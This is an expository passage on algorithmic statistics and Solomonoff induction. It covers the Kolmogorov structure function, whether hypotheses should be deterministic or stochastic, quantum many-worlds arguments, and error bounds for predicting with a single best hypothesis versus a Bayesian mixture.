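Minimum description length, as statisticians practise it, is only loosely related to Solomonoff's theory. *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2016) reports that Rissanen described the role of the algorithmic theory as "inspirational, only". Sterkenburg notes that computability plays no fundamental part in Rissanen's principle and, citing Peter Grünwald's 2007 textbook, that the principle measures the complexity of families of hypotheses rather than single ones.

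The second part of the code, which describes the data, must use the hypothesis's own probabilities. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show why with a string of $n$ zeros. If the second part could be any short program, "fair coin" and "always zero" would tie, because "print $n$ zeros" is short under either hypothesis. When the code uses each hypothesis's own probabilities, "fair coin" needs $n$ bits for the data and "always zero" needs none.

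### The structure function

In 1974 Andrei Kolmogorov proposed an algorithmic version of this idea that doesn't mention probability. A hypothesis about a string $x$ is a finite set $S$ that contains it. The complexity $K(S)$ is the length of the shortest program that lists the members of $S$ and halts, and picking out $x$ from the list takes about $\log_2 |S|$ bits, where $|S|$ is the number of members. The Kolmogorov structure function gives the size of the smallest set available at each level of complexity $\alpha$:

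$$h_x(\alpha) = \min\{\log_2 |S| : x \in S,\ K(S) \le \alpha\}$$

For the string with 250 ones, $h_x$ falls from 1,000 to about 807 as $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 10. After that, each bit added to the hypothesis can only halve the set, for instance by fixing the first bit of the string, so $h_x$ falls by one per bit and reaches zero at $\alpha = 817$.

In *Algorithmic Statistics*, Gács, Tromp and Vitányi call a set an algorithmic sufficient statistic if its two-part description is as short as the shortest program for the data. Both 817-bit rows of the table meet this condition. The simplest set that meets it is the minimal sufficient statistic, which here is the set of strings with 250 ones. Vereshchagin and Vitányi interpret its complexity as the amount of meaningful information in the data. A more complex set also models the noise, and statisticians call this overfitting.

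The randomness deficiency of a string $x$ in a set $S$ measures how well the set fits the string. It equals $\log_2|S| - K(x \mid S)$, where $K(x \mid S)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ when given $S$. A typical member of $S$ has a deficiency near zero. For the set of all 1,000-bit strings, our string's deficiency is about 1,000 − 817 = 183 bits, because it has unusually few ones.

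Vereshchagin and Vitányi's central theorem is that, among sets up to any given complexity, the one with the shortest two-part code also makes the data as typical as possible, up to terms logarithmic in the string's length. The theorem holds for every individual string, even if the true source is not among the hypotheses. Solomonoff's convergence theorem, by contrast, assumes realizability and bounds an average. But their result is about explaining a complete string, so it doesn't guarantee good predictions of later bits.

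No program can reliably find the minimal sufficient statistic either, even if it is given $K(x)$ as well as $x$. A program can keep finding shorter two-part codes, but it can't determine when it has found the last one.

### Sets, distributions and functions with an input

This argument may not depend on probabilities, since Kolmogorov's sets have none. A hypothesis could also be a computable probability distribution or a total function, which is a computable function that gives an output for every input. If the hypothesis is a function, the second part of the code is the shortest input that produces the data.

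Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that the three forms are interchangeable up to logarithmic terms. The conversions are simple:

1. To turn a set into a distribution, give each member the same probability.
2. To turn a distribution into a function, assign each string a code word of about $-\log_2 P(x)$ bits, which a standard method called the Shannon–Fano code provides. The function decodes the words.
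3. To turn a function into a set, run it on all inputs of the relevant length and collect the outputs.

The first two conversions add only a constant number of bits to the hypothesis. The third also encodes the length of the inputs, which takes roughly $\log_2 n$ bits for a string of length $n$.

One can also turn a distribution directly into a set by collecting every string at least about as probable as the data. For example, encoding our string with the distribution for a coin that lands on 1 a quarter of the time takes about 811 bits. The corresponding set contains the strings with at most 250 ones, and specifying a member takes about 807 bits.

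Vereshchagin and Vitányi turn a set $S$ into a predictor. Among the members of $S$ that agree with the data so far, some fraction continue with a 1, and the predictor uses that fraction as the probability of a 1 at the next step. Its total score on any member of $S$ is exactly $\log_2|S|$ bits.

These results also give considerable support to the opposing view. A function with an input is a deterministic hypothesis, and it captures the same pattern as a distribution. A hypothesis must leave part of the data undetermined to separate pattern from noise, but it can do this with an unspecified input or a list of possibilities. The argument therefore counts against single-sequence programs but gives no reason to prefer stochastic hypotheses to random-input programs.

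However, Vereshchagin and Shen (2016) note in *Algorithmic statistics* that replacing distributions with sets can fail when one model must explain several independent results of the same experiment. For example, if a die lands on six half the time, a set of possible faces can include or exclude six but can't express how often it comes up.

The logarithmic terms can also be large compared with the hypothesis. For a 1,000-bit string, $\log_2 n$ is about 10 bits, as long as the whole hypothesis in our example. Gács and colleagues warn that for very regular data, such terms can outweigh everything else in the comparison.

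### Data with no simple stochastic model

The separation into pattern and noise fails for some strings. Kolmogorov distinguished two senses in which a string can be random. A string is random in the negative sense if it has no simple description, and in the positive sense if it is also a typical member of a simple set, as a series of coin flips is typical of the set of all strings of its length.

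Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that some strings are random only in the negative sense. For example, some million-bit strings have a complexity of about 999,000 bits but are atypical, by about 1,000 bits, of every set noticeably simpler than the string. Researchers call such strings non-stochastic. The only good explanation of a non-stochastic string is roughly as long as its shortest program, so allowing probabilities in the hypothesis gains almost nothing.

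Leonid Levin told Vereshchagin and Vitányi that he never published his results on the subject because he doubted that such strings ever occur as data. He argued that they would have to contain a lot of information about the halting problem.

Vereshchagin and Shen prove a result that supports this doubt, using a version of the universal prior for finite strings. A string of length $n$ is exceptional here if no distribution with complexity at most $\alpha$ bits fits it to within $\alpha$ bits of deficiency. The total prior probability of exceptional strings is at most $2^{-\alpha}$ times a fixed power of $n$. The universal prior dominates the output distribution of every randomized program, so simple programs almost never produce exceptional strings.

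Vereshchagin and Vitányi nevertheless think they could be common in small samples from complex processes. The proof allows this, because its bound for a particular program weakens as the program gets longer. An agent with stochastic hypotheses can therefore expect data from simple sources to suit it, but it has no such assurance about a source whose description is as long as the data.

### Whether the split is only a convention

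Critics can object that the line between pattern and noise depends on our interests. Gács and colleagues give the example of a painting, where the relevant information could be the image, the brush strokes or even finer detail. The line may also depend on the learner. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) defines structure relative to an observer's computing power, and *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) holds that the same market data can be noise to one learner and structure to another.

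Vitányi gives a mathematical version of the objection. Suppose the universal machine is allowed as a hypothesis. It takes a constant number of bits to state, and its input can be the shortest program for the data. Together, the machine and the program form a two-part code about as short as any other, whatever the data. The universal machine is then always the simplest adequate hypothesis, and all the information in the data counts as noise.

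His answer is to allow only total functions. This excludes the universal machine, which runs forever on some inputs, and no total computable function can simulate all the others. With this restriction, the amount of pattern in a string is the same, up to a logarithmic term, whether one measures it with sets, distributions or functions. Vereshchagin and Vitányi add that the structure function hardly changes if one re-encodes the data with a simple, computable, one-to-one mapping of the set of all strings onto itself. The split is therefore less arbitrary than the painting suggests, although someone still has to decide what to record as data.

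This answer doesn't work for Solomonoff's own hypothesis class, which includes all lower semicomputable semimeasures. Vereshchagin and Shen warn that allowing models of this kind would give every string a simple model. The universal mixture is itself such a semimeasure. Used as a single hypothesis, it takes a constant number of bits to state, and because it dominates all the others, no two-part code can be shorter than the one it gives by more than a constant. The objection therefore holds against using the full class to separate pattern from noise, but it doesn't affect the agent's predictions, which don't depend on that separation.

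### Effectiveness instead of simplicity

Sterkenburg reaches a probabilistic reading of Solomonoff's predictor by another route, starting from the hypothesis class. He examines a popular argument for Occam's razor. The argument notes that the predictor favours data with short programs and that Solomonoff proved it reliable, and concludes that a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. Sterkenburg restates it using the equivalence theorem of Wood and colleagues:

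1. Solomonoff's predictors are exactly the Bayesian mixtures of all effective probability assignments, with effective weights. "Effective" here means lower semicomputable.
2. A Bayesian mixture of countably many hypotheses is reliable if the true source is one of them. This is true of any such class and any positive weights.
3. Predictors that assume an effective source are therefore reliable if the source is effective.

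The conclusion repeats the assumption, and simplicity does no work in reaching it. Sterkenburg concludes that effectiveness is the predictor's real inductive assumption.

Sterkenburg compares the theorem with one that Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. De Finetti showed that any predictor that gives the same probability to all sequences with the same number of 0s and the same number of 1s is a mixture of coins with different biases. He took this as a reason to stop talking about a coin's unknown bias and to talk only about the predictor. Sterkenburg instead uses such theorems to go from the predictor to the mixture, because the mixture shows what the predictor assumes about the data.

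Sterkenburg finds the assumption more natural as a limit on people than as a claim about nature, since any prediction method we can design must be effective. On this reading, the hypotheses in the mixture are rival predictors, and the mixture predicts nearly as well as the best of them. A predictor can give a 70% chance of rain without anyone having to believe that chance governs the weather.

This is a good reason to describe the agent as a mixture of probability assignments, but it doesn't show that the agent would predict worse if we described it with a machine and a random tape. Sterkenburg's argument relies on the two descriptions being equivalent.

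This argument also requires a different hypothesis class from the argument about pattern and noise, so a defender of probabilities can't use both for the same class. The mixture is effective only because its class includes Levin's semimeasures, but these include the universal hypotheses that make the split between pattern and noise trivial.

### Practical reasons

Stochastic hypotheses also keep the prior separate from the likelihood, which is the probability that a hypothesis assigns to the data. In the earlier tape example, the weight of the program 1001000 combines the contributions of the bits that select the fair coin and the bits that reproduce the flips. With a stochastic hypothesis, the two contributions are separate factors, so people can disagree about how plausible the hypothesis was at the start while agreeing about how well it fits the data.

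Keeping them separate also makes it easy to adjust one factor. In *Computable priors sharpened into Occam's razors*, Bickel (2016) proposes a prior that penalizes noisy processes by multiplying the initial weight of each process by $2^{-H}$, where $H$ is the average number of bits of randomness it produces per observation. Before rescaling, this halves the weight of a fair coin and doesn't change the weight of a process without noise.

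Probabilities also let us compare imperfect hypotheses. Suppose one rule for predicting rain is wrong on 10 days out of 1,000 and another is wrong on 100. If each rule is treated as a program that outputs a single sequence, its probability falls to zero after its first mistake. If the rules instead come with error rates of 1% and 10%, encoding the record takes about 81 bits with the first and 469 with the second, so the data favour the first rule by 388 bits.

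A defender of single-sequence programs can reply that a program could list the exceptions. For the better rule, stating the number of exceptions and their dates takes about 88 bits, close to the number of bits the stochastic version requires. But a program that applies the rule and corrects only those ten days will predict the next day with certainty, even though the rule has been wrong on one day in a hundred.

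## The view that hypotheses should be deterministic

A program that lists a rule's past exceptions predicts tomorrow with too much confidence. A program with random input avoids this by reading each exception from its input tape when needed. It doesn't fix tomorrow's outcome, because that part of the tape is still unread. Defenders of deterministic hypotheses explain all apparent chance this way. On their view, the program contains no probabilities, and a chance event is input that the program hasn't read yet.

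A computer card game shows why this is plausible. The game can shuffle the whole deck before play starts, which puts all the uncertainty in the initial state, or it can draw a random card whenever a player needs one, which puts the uncertainty in events during play. The players face the same probabilities either way.

Solomonoff suggested a reading of this kind in 1964. In a passage that Sterkenburg quotes, Solomonoff treats the machine's input as the "cause" of the observed output. He assumes that all inputs of a given length are equally probable, because we have no prior reason to prefer one to another. The coin flips then represent the agent's ignorance of the cause, and nothing in the world has to be random.

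### A single sum of bits

This view is attractive partly because a single quantity, program length, replaces the prior and the likelihood. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, uses length to compare physical theories. For a deterministic theory, he adds up the bits needed for the initial conditions, the laws and the observer's location, and he selects the shortest theory that reproduces the observations exactly. A probabilistic theory also needs bits to encode the observations, as in a two-part code. If the theory is written as a program that reads a random tape, these extra bits are part of the program's input.

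For example, suppose theory A takes 40 bits of code and must read 60 bits of input to reproduce the data, while theory B takes 70 bits of code and reads 20. The totals are 100 and 90, so B has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of A. We don't have to decide which bits describe a law, an initial state or a chance event.

Deterministic hypotheses are also attractive because each one either fits the data or is ruled out. Hutter compares two explanations of the binary digits of π. The fair-coin hypothesis is very simple but needs one bit to encode each digit. The other explanation is a program that computes π, which a single wrong digit would rule out. The program is longer but needs no further input, so if it is 200 bits longer, it gives the shorter description once there are more than 200 digits.

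This second attraction applies only to programs that can print only one sequence. A program that copies its input tape can print any string, so no data can contradict it. Data can decisively test the laws themselves only in a world without unexplained noise.

### Schmidhuber's computable universes

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has proposed that we live in such a world. In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), he imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every computable universe on one machine. Each universe evolves in discrete time steps, and a finite number of bits describes its state at each step. The machine spends every second instruction on the first program, every second remaining instruction on the second, and so on, so it eventually reaches every step of every universe.

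The program that computes all universes is very short. A program for just one universe is usually long because it has to include that universe's noise, which has no short description. Schmidhuber concludes that computing all universes takes less information than computing only ours.

However, an agent trying to predict its own observations loses this saving, because it must also specify which universe it is in. Hutter shows that this takes about as many bits as writing the program for that universe directly. His extreme example is the string made by writing the binary numbers 1, 10, 11, 100 and so on end to end. A very short program prints this string, which contains every finite string, including any finite record of our universe. But specifying where that record starts and ends takes as much information as the record itself.

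Three years later, in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber argued that any source of true randomness leaves us with an unsatisfactory explanation, since random strings have no compact description. The apparent noise in our own universe could instead come from a pseudorandom generator, a short deterministic subroutine whose output looks random. A single-sequence program would then output the entire history of the universe.

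This proposal has empirical consequences. Schmidhuber used a prior that favours fast programs as well as short ones to predict that the decay times of widely separated neutrons follow a common hidden rule. He expected the same of measurements on entangled particles, whose results are correlated even when the particles are far apart.

To see how strong the evidence would be, suppose the generator takes 100 bits of code and starts from a 64-bit number, called a seed. These 164 bits would specify any number of outcomes, whereas the fair-coin hypothesis needs one bit for each. If the generator matched all of the first 1,000 outcomes, it would describe them in about 836 fewer bits. The probability that 1,000 real coin flips would match the output from any of the $2^{64}$ seeds is at most $2^{-936}$.

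Failing to find a generator is much weaker evidence, because nobody can test every short program. Schmidhuber pointed out that the second billion binary digits of π also look random. He acknowledged that his prediction had no empirical support, and suggested that perhaps nobody had looked systematically. Until someone finds such a generator, a defender of deterministic hypotheses has to leave quantum outcomes on the tape.

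### Many worlds and collapse

Quantum mechanics seems to have a deterministic law that needs no generator. Schrödinger's equation fixes how the wave function, which assigns a number called an amplitude to each possible state, changes over time. Physicists disagree about what happens during measurement. On one account, measurement collapses the wave function to a single outcome. The Born rule gives the probability of each outcome as the squared size of its amplitude. On Hugh Everett's many-worlds interpretation, every outcome occurs in its own branch, without collapse, and the observer in each branch sees only that branch's outcome.

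An inductive agent has to predict its own observations, but the wave equation alone describes all the branches. A deterministic hypothesis must therefore add an index that picks out the agent's branch. This index is part of the bridge rule, which locates the agent's observations in the universe the hypothesis describes. The table compares the two accounts after 1,000 measurements, each with two equally likely outcomes.

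| Part of the hypothesis | Collapse law | Wave equation with branch index |
|---|---|---|
| Wave equation | the same code | the same code |
| Rule for outcomes | code for collapsing to one outcome | code for selecting one branch |
| The 1,000 outcomes | $-\log_2 2^{-1000}$ = 1,000 bits | an index of 1,000 bits |

Each account needs one bit for each fair binary outcome, so the branch index soon becomes the largest part of the agent's address. Hutter estimates that specifying a person takes about 111 bits: 75 for the star, 3 for the planet and 33 for the individual. The branch index is longer than that after 112 fair binary measurements.

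Unequal probabilities make the two columns even more alike. Suppose the outcomes have probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4, and 1,000 measurements yield the rarer outcome 250 times. An index that uses one bit for every split takes 1,000 bits, while a code based on the Born rule takes about 811. To be as short, the index must use shorter codes for branches with larger amplitudes, so the many-worlds program has to include the Born rule too.

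Some defenders of many worlds hope to derive the Born rule from the wave function instead of adding it as a postulate. Randall (2016), in *Quantum Probability as an Application of Data Compression Principles*, argues that squared amplitude is the only measure that doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of how to divide up the wave function. He says that counting branches conflicts with treating the wave function as real. If he is right, the Born rule is less of an extra postulate, but a program that predicts observations still needs instructions for reading the index.

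### Whether many worlds is simpler

Both sides of this debate appeal to simplicity. *Ockham's razor and the interpretations of quantum mechanics* (2017) quotes the physicist Anton Zeilinger, who asks why anyone should invent so many worlds when other interpretations do the same without them. It also quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who lists Ockham's razor among the motivations for many worlds.

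Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, answers the first objection in *Decoherence is Simple*. He argues that the number of worlds is irrelevant because Solomonoff induction counts the bits in a program, not the memory it uses. His example is a spaceship that travels too far away for us to interact with it again. A theory on which the ship then vanishes contains fewer objects, but it needs an extra law to make things vanish. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) expresses similar doubt that cutting off branches is simpler than keeping what Schrödinger's equation predicts.

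This is a good reply to Zeilinger, but it doesn't show that many worlds gives the shorter program for an agent's observations. By Yudkowsky's own standard, a theory is penalized for whatever it must specify explicitly, and a program that predicts one observer's data must specify the branch. The comparison then depends on the middle row of the table. A program that keeps every branch doesn't need an instruction to delete the others, but it has to track which branch the agent is in. Any difference in length is probably small, and depends on the universal machine. It doesn't affect prediction, because both accounts give the same probabilities to all observations.

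One can still prefer many worlds because its physical laws are simpler on their own, but the Solomonoff prior assigns weights to complete programs for the data.

### The dispute over incompressible data

Quantum measurements produce strings that appear to have no short description, and some people have taken this as evidence against the whole framework. A LessWrong forum post, *Born rule or universal prior?*, asks readers to estimate the complexity of a million quantum coin flips. The Born rule implies about a million bits, but the post claims that the universal prior implies substantially less. A companion post, *Born probabilities vs. the universal prior*, adds that after a million random-looking flips, their complexity is already "sunk", so a run of 1,000 heads should seem more probable next than a more random sequence.

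The companion post is right about that comparison. Consider a program that copies a million bits from the tape and then prints only heads. If it is 25 bits longer than the fair-coin program, the agent gives the run of heads a probability of at least roughly $2^{-25}$, or one in 34 million, while the Born rule gives it only $2^{-1000}$. But one in 34 million is still small, so the fair coin can keep nearly all of the weight, and most of the sequences it predicts look random.

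In the discussion, one participant explained that a program of this kind has to specify when the switch happens, which lowers its weight. The post's author replied that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so the penalty could be small even after a huge number of flips. But only finitely many numbers have descriptions below any given length, so the weight of "switch now" relative to the fair coin tends to zero as the flips continue.

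Another reply argued that anyone who would abandon the universal prior for the fair coin after failing to find a pattern must have given both some weight from the start, and that a mixture of the two is itself a universal prior. The author conceded, explaining that he had pictured the universal prior as a mixture of deterministic programs that print infinite strings. A note on the post credits a comment by Wei Dai, another forum member, with showing why the post is wrong.

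The mistake was to leave out the tape, because without it the hypothesis class does not include the fair coin. Incompressible data therefore count against the strict form of determinism, though the earlier regret bound shows that even this agent loses little per flip.

### Where the coin flips come from

The main objection to the deterministic view is that it only moves chance from the program to its input, because it assumes that the bits on the input tape are fair coin flips.

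Schmidhuber's answer is to run the machine on all possible inputs and add up the weights of those whose output begins with the data. Nothing in this procedure is random, since it runs every input. But it still requires weights, and halving the weight for each additional bit gives exactly the probabilities of a fair coin. Hutter explicitly makes a similar assumption, that our universe is chosen at random from all programs up to some very large length. These weights are still probabilities, even though a defender can interpret them as degrees of ignorance.

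Sterkenburg's theorem that a biased coin gives the same class of priors bears directly on this exchange. With a biased coin, a program that copies the tape no longer behaves like a fair coin, but another program can read the flips in pairs, print 0 for 01 and 1 for 10, and ignore 00 and 11. Since 01 and 10 are equally likely, its output is perfectly fair. The general proof has three main steps:

1. As in the proof of exact equivalence, write the prior as a weighted sum of the machines' output probabilities. Each weight is now the probability that the source produces that machine's code word.
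2. Show that these output probabilities still include every lower semicomputable semimeasure. The sum is therefore a universal mixture, whatever the source.
3. To change sources, choose new code words whose probabilities under the new source add up to the old weights. Then rewrite each machine so that it produces its old output probabilities from the new input.

The source must give every code word a positive probability. The theorem also excludes a tape that is certain to contain only zeros. With that tape, the machine would print the same output every time, and the agent would have only one hypothesis.

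The theorem gives the deterministic view some support. A fair coin and a heavily biased one lead to the same class of priors, so using a fair coin doesn't commit anyone to the claim that the world contains fair chances. But the theorem also undermines Solomonoff's appeal to indifference between inputs of equal length. It also doesn't help someone who wants to do without randomness altogether, because every source it allows must supply uncertainty indefinitely.

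It gives the most support to the view that the form of the hypotheses makes no difference, but only for the class of priors as a whole. With the same machine, switching to the biased coin lowers the probability of the code word 1001 from 0.0625 to 0.0081, so a designer who has already chosen a machine must still choose the coin.

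## Noisy data: keeping every hypothesis or picking one

Random-input programs and stochastic hypotheses are equivalent for agents that average over all their hypotheses. But people and learning algorithms often predict with only the hypothesis that best explains the data. The form of the hypotheses then matters, and the difference is clearest when the data are noisy.

### One thousand flips of a biased coin

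Suppose a coin lands on heads 70% of the time, and 1,000 flips produce exactly 700 heads. A stochastic hypothesis with the right bias needs 0.515 bits to encode each head and 1.737 bits for each tail, or about 881 bits for all the data. Stating the bias takes about 5 more bits, for a total of about 886.

A single-sequence program can describe the same flips by giving the number of heads and the sequence's position in a list of all sequences with that many heads, the same method used earlier for the string with 250 ones. The number takes 10 bits and the position takes 876, so the total is again 886.

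This tie reflects a general result. In *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, Poland and Hutter (2005) prove that for every computable stochastic hypothesis, some program prints the data and is at most a constant number of bits longer than the two-part code. Their proof uses arithmetic coding, which divides the interval from 0 to 1 in the same way as the earlier simulation of a biased coin. Data with probability $P$ get a segment of width $P$, so a binary fraction with about $-\log_2 P$ digits can identify them. A fixed decoder then turns the hypothesis and the fraction back into the data.

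The code length of the deterministic explanation therefore exceeds that of the stochastic one by at most a constant. But the two explanations make different predictions about flip 1,001. The stochastic hypothesis gives heads a probability of 70%. The single-sequence program describes only the first 1,000 flips, so anything it prints next comes from an instruction that has never been tested against data. It might print only tails, or alternate between heads and tails, and either instruction would add almost nothing to the program's length.

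If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, guessing heads every time will be wrong on 30% of future flips. A program that alternates between heads and tails will be wrong on half of them. Even a program whose later output is 70% heads will be wrong on 42%, because its heads are independent of the coin's.

Averaging over single-sequence programs largely solves this problem. Some of these programs give a position in the list of all 2,000-flip sequences with 1,400 heads. Each is about 1,768 bits long, so it has almost no weight compared with the 886-bit program. But about $2^{876}$ of them agree with the first 1,000 flips, and together they weigh as much as one program of 892 bits. The next flip is heads in exactly 70% of them, because their remaining 1,000 flips must include 700 heads. Programs that print the first 1,000 flips and then only heads or only tails may have more weight at first, but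 a few more flips rule them out. The proportion of programs that predict heads next reflects the coin's bias, and an agent loses this information if it picks only one program.

A random-input program avoids the problem because the rest of its tape is still unread. But to pick only the code for the biased coin, the agent must mark where the code ends and the random input begins. This separates the hypothesis from the noise, just as a stochastic hypothesis does.

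### Counting mistakes

Noise isn't the only reason to keep every hypothesis. Suppose that all the hypotheses are deterministic, one of them is true, and the true one has a prior weight of 1/1,024. An agent could predict by weighted majority vote, choosing whichever next bit has more weight behind it. The number of mistakes it can make is easy to bound:

1. The total weight starts at no more than 1.
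2. Whenever the vote is wrong, hypotheses with at least half of the remaining weight predicted the wrong bit, and the data rule them out.
3. After $k$ mistakes, the remaining weight is therefore at most $2^{-k}$.
4. The true hypothesis always survives, so the remaining weight never falls below 1/1,024, which is $2^{-10}$. The vote can't be wrong more than 10 times.

An agent that follows the single heaviest hypothesis has a much weaker guarantee. Each mistake is certain to rule out only the hypothesis it was following. At most 1,023 rivals can weigh as much as the true hypothesis, so the agent can make up to 1,023 mistakes. (Counting eliminated hypotheses also helps to bound the number of queries for a predictor that can ask for help.)

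Poland and Hutter give an example that reaches this limit. It has 1,024 hypotheses of equal weight. The first prints only 0s, the second prints one 1 and then 0s, the third prints two 1s and then 0s, and so on. The last hypothesis, which is the true one, prints 1s forever. If the agent always breaks ties in favour of the earliest surviving hypothesis, it wrongly predicts a 0 at each of the first 1,023 steps. Lowering the weights very slightly from each hypothesis to the next would cause the same mistakes without any ties.

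On the same data, only one surviving hypothesis predicts a 0 at each step, so a majority vote is correct until only two hypotheses are left, when a tie may cause one mistake. The evidence that the next bit is a 1 comes from the agreement of hundreds of hypotheses, and an agent that consults only one of them can't use that evidence.

### Two ways to predict with the best hypothesis

Poland and Hutter study single-best prediction for any countable class of hypotheses, deterministic or stochastic. They score each hypothesis by its prior weight times the probability it gives the data, so the highest-scoring hypothesis gives the shortest two-part code. There are two natural ways to turn these scores into predictions.

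The static method finds the best hypothesis for the data so far and uses its prediction. Poland and Hutter note that much of machine learning approximates this method, including training a neural network with a penalty against overfitting. The dynamic method searches again for each possible next bit, finding the best score for the data followed by a 0 and for the data followed by a 1, then divides each by the current best score.

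The earlier agent with weights of 1/2 for "all zeros", 1/4 for "alternating" and 1/4 for "fair coin" shows how these methods differ. After a single 0, "all zeros" has the best score, 1/2. The best score for 00 is also 1/2, from "all zeros", and the best score for 01 is 1/4, from "alternating". Dividing these two scores by the score for the first 0 gives dynamic predictions of 1 for a 0 and 1/2 for a 1. These add up to more than one, so the agent rescales them to 2/3 and 1/3.

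| Method | Probability that the next bit is 0 |
|---|---|
| Static | 1 |
| Dynamic, rescaled | 2/3 |
| Bayesian mixture | 9/14, or about 0.64 |

If the true process is in the class, the predictions of both methods converge to the true probabilities with probability one, but the guarantees on how fast they converge are far weaker than for the mixture. The table gives upper bounds on the total expected squared error over an infinite future, where $w$ is the prior weight of the true process.

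| Method | Limit | Limit if $w$ = 1/1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian mixture | $\ln(1/w)$ | 6.9 |
| Dynamic, rescaled | $2/w$ | 2,048 |
| Dynamic | $8/w$ | 8,192 |
| Static | $21/w$ | 21,504 |
| Static, rescaled | $32/w$ | 32,768 |

For the earlier process with a 100-bit description, where the mixture's limit was about 69, the other limits exceed $10^{30}$.

The proof for the rescaled dynamic method shows where the exponential gap comes from. Let $\varrho(x)$ be the best score for the data $x$, and let $\mu$ be the true process.

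1. Since $\varrho(x)$ is at least $w\mu(x)$, the unscaled predictions lose at most $\ln(1/w)$ against the truth. The mixture's proof has the same step.
2. Different hypotheses can be best for $x0$ and $x1$, so $\varrho(x0)+\varrho(x1)$ can exceed $\varrho(x)$. Rescaling the predictions then adds a cost, which is at most the excess divided by $\varrho(x)$.
3. To find the expected cost, multiply by $\mu(x)$ and add up over all strings. The ratio $\mu(x)/\varrho(x)$ is at most $1/w$.
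4. The excesses add up to at most one over all strings, because most terms cancel between one step and the next. The total cost of rescaling is therefore at most $1/w$.

The mixture avoids this cost because its probabilities for $x0$ and $x1$ never add up to more than its probability for $x$.

The gap appears in the example with 1,024 sequences. At each of the first 1,023 steps, the rescaled dynamic method gives both bits a probability of 1/2, for a total squared error of 511.5. The static method's total reaches 2,046 if ties are broken unluckily, while the mixture's total is about 1.3.

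### What changes when the source is random

Poland and Hutter show that the exponential bound can't be improved in general, even if every hypothesis is a coin. In their example, all the coins have equal weight. The true coin is fair, and its rivals land on heads with probabilities 3/4, 5/8, 9/16 and so on, each half as far from 1/2 as the one before. With 1,023 rivals, the total expected squared error in the probability of heads is at least about 12 for single-best prediction and at most about 3.5 for the mixture.

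But these errors do much less harm. Suppose a rival's bias differs from 1/2 by $\varepsilon$. It takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ flips to tell it from a fair coin, and until then, following it adds an error of $\varepsilon^2$ per flip. Each rival therefore adds roughly the same amount to the total error, however close it is to the truth. The total grows with the number of rivals, but the average error per flip falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of flips.

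Poland and Hutter consider this tolerable in practice and contrast it with the deterministic example, where the error stays large for about $1/w$ steps. The cases differ because a coin that fits a long record of flips must have nearly the right bias, while a single-sequence program can fit the whole record and still be completely wrong about the next bit. They add that other researchers have proved that, for independent flips of the same coin, the error falls quickly if the prior weights shrink fast enough from one hypothesis to the next.

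Noisy data may also lead an agent to pick a deterministic hypothesis by accident. Suppose the class contains "always 0" and "fair coin" with equal weight, and the coin is the true source. If the first flip is a 0, the static method picks "always 0" and gives a 1 probability 0. The next flip is a 1 half the time, and the agent's logarithmic score is then infinite. The mixture would have given the 1 a probability of 1/6, for a score of 2.6 bits. For this reason, Poland and Hutter state their bounds for the static method in terms of squared error.

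The chosen hypothesis may also keep changing. If observations are independent and no possible outcome has a probability below some fixed positive level, the choice eventually stops changing with probability one. This covers, for example, sources that alternate between coin flips and the binary digits of π. But Poland and Hutter also construct a pair of hypotheses, one of them a fair coin, for which the choice switches forever between the two with probability at least 3/4 when the coin is the true source. The static predictions still converge, because the difference between the two hypotheses' probabilities for the next bit shrinks to zero.

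### Predicting with the shortest program

An agent could keep only the largest term of the sum in the Solomonoff prior $M(x)$, which is $m(x) = 2^{-Km(x)}$, where $Km(x)$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$. In *Sequential Predictions based on Algorithmic Complexity*, Hutter (2005) asks whether this agent predicts as well as one that uses $M$.

Two results give good reason to expect the agent to predict well using $m$. For data from any computable source, $m(x)$ stays within a constant factor of $M(x)$ with probability one. On a computable sequence, the agent's prediction $m(xa)/m(x)$ for the correct next bit $a$ is exactly 1 at all but at most $k$ steps, where $k$ is the length of the shortest program for the sequence.

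However, the agent can also give a value of 1 to the wrong bit, since the shortest programs for $x0$ and $x1$ may be equally long. Hutter adapts the example of 1s followed by zeros to a universal machine, with the roles of the bits reversed. This machine can run any program for an ordinary machine after a 64-bit prefix, so it isn't obviously unreasonable. Yet on a sequence of all zeros, the agent gives the wrong bit as high a value as the right one $2^{64}-2$ times. The agent eventually learns the sequence, but far too late to be useful.

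The agent may never learn from noisy data. Program lengths are whole numbers, so its unscaled predictions can only be 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. After rescaling, the possible values nearest 0.7 are 2/3 and 4/5. The agent's prediction for the coin with a bias of 0.7 is therefore always wrong by at least 0.03, however many flips it sees.

Hutter shows that, besides having an error of 0.03, the agent can make bad decisions forever. He considers a machine that copies its input but holds back its output until it reads a 0. To print a string that ends in 1, a program needs an extra 0 to release the output, so it is one bit longer than the program for the same string ending in 0. The agent therefore gives a 0 twice the probability of a 1, even when the data are fair coin flips.

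Suppose wrongly predicting 0 gives a loss of 1 and wrongly predicting 1 gives a loss of 2/3. For a fair coin, predicting 1 is better, with an average loss of 1/3, but the agent predicts 0 and has an average loss of 1/2. Hutter makes the machine universal by adding a long prefix after which it can run any other program, and the result still holds with high probability.

Adding up the weights of all the programs removes the bias in this example. A string $x$ of $n$ bits followed by a 0 has one program, with weight $2^{-(n+2)}$. If a 1 follows $x$, the machine can release the output after one, two, three or more 1s, which gives programs with weights $2^{-(n+3)}$, $2^{-(n+4)}$ and so on. These also add up to $2^{-(n+2)}$, so 0 and 1 each get a probability of 1/2.

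Hutter also considers an agent that finds the shortest program that outputs the data and predicts whatever that program prints next. Its predictions are always 0 or 1, not just at flip 1,001, so they can't converge to a coin's probabilities.

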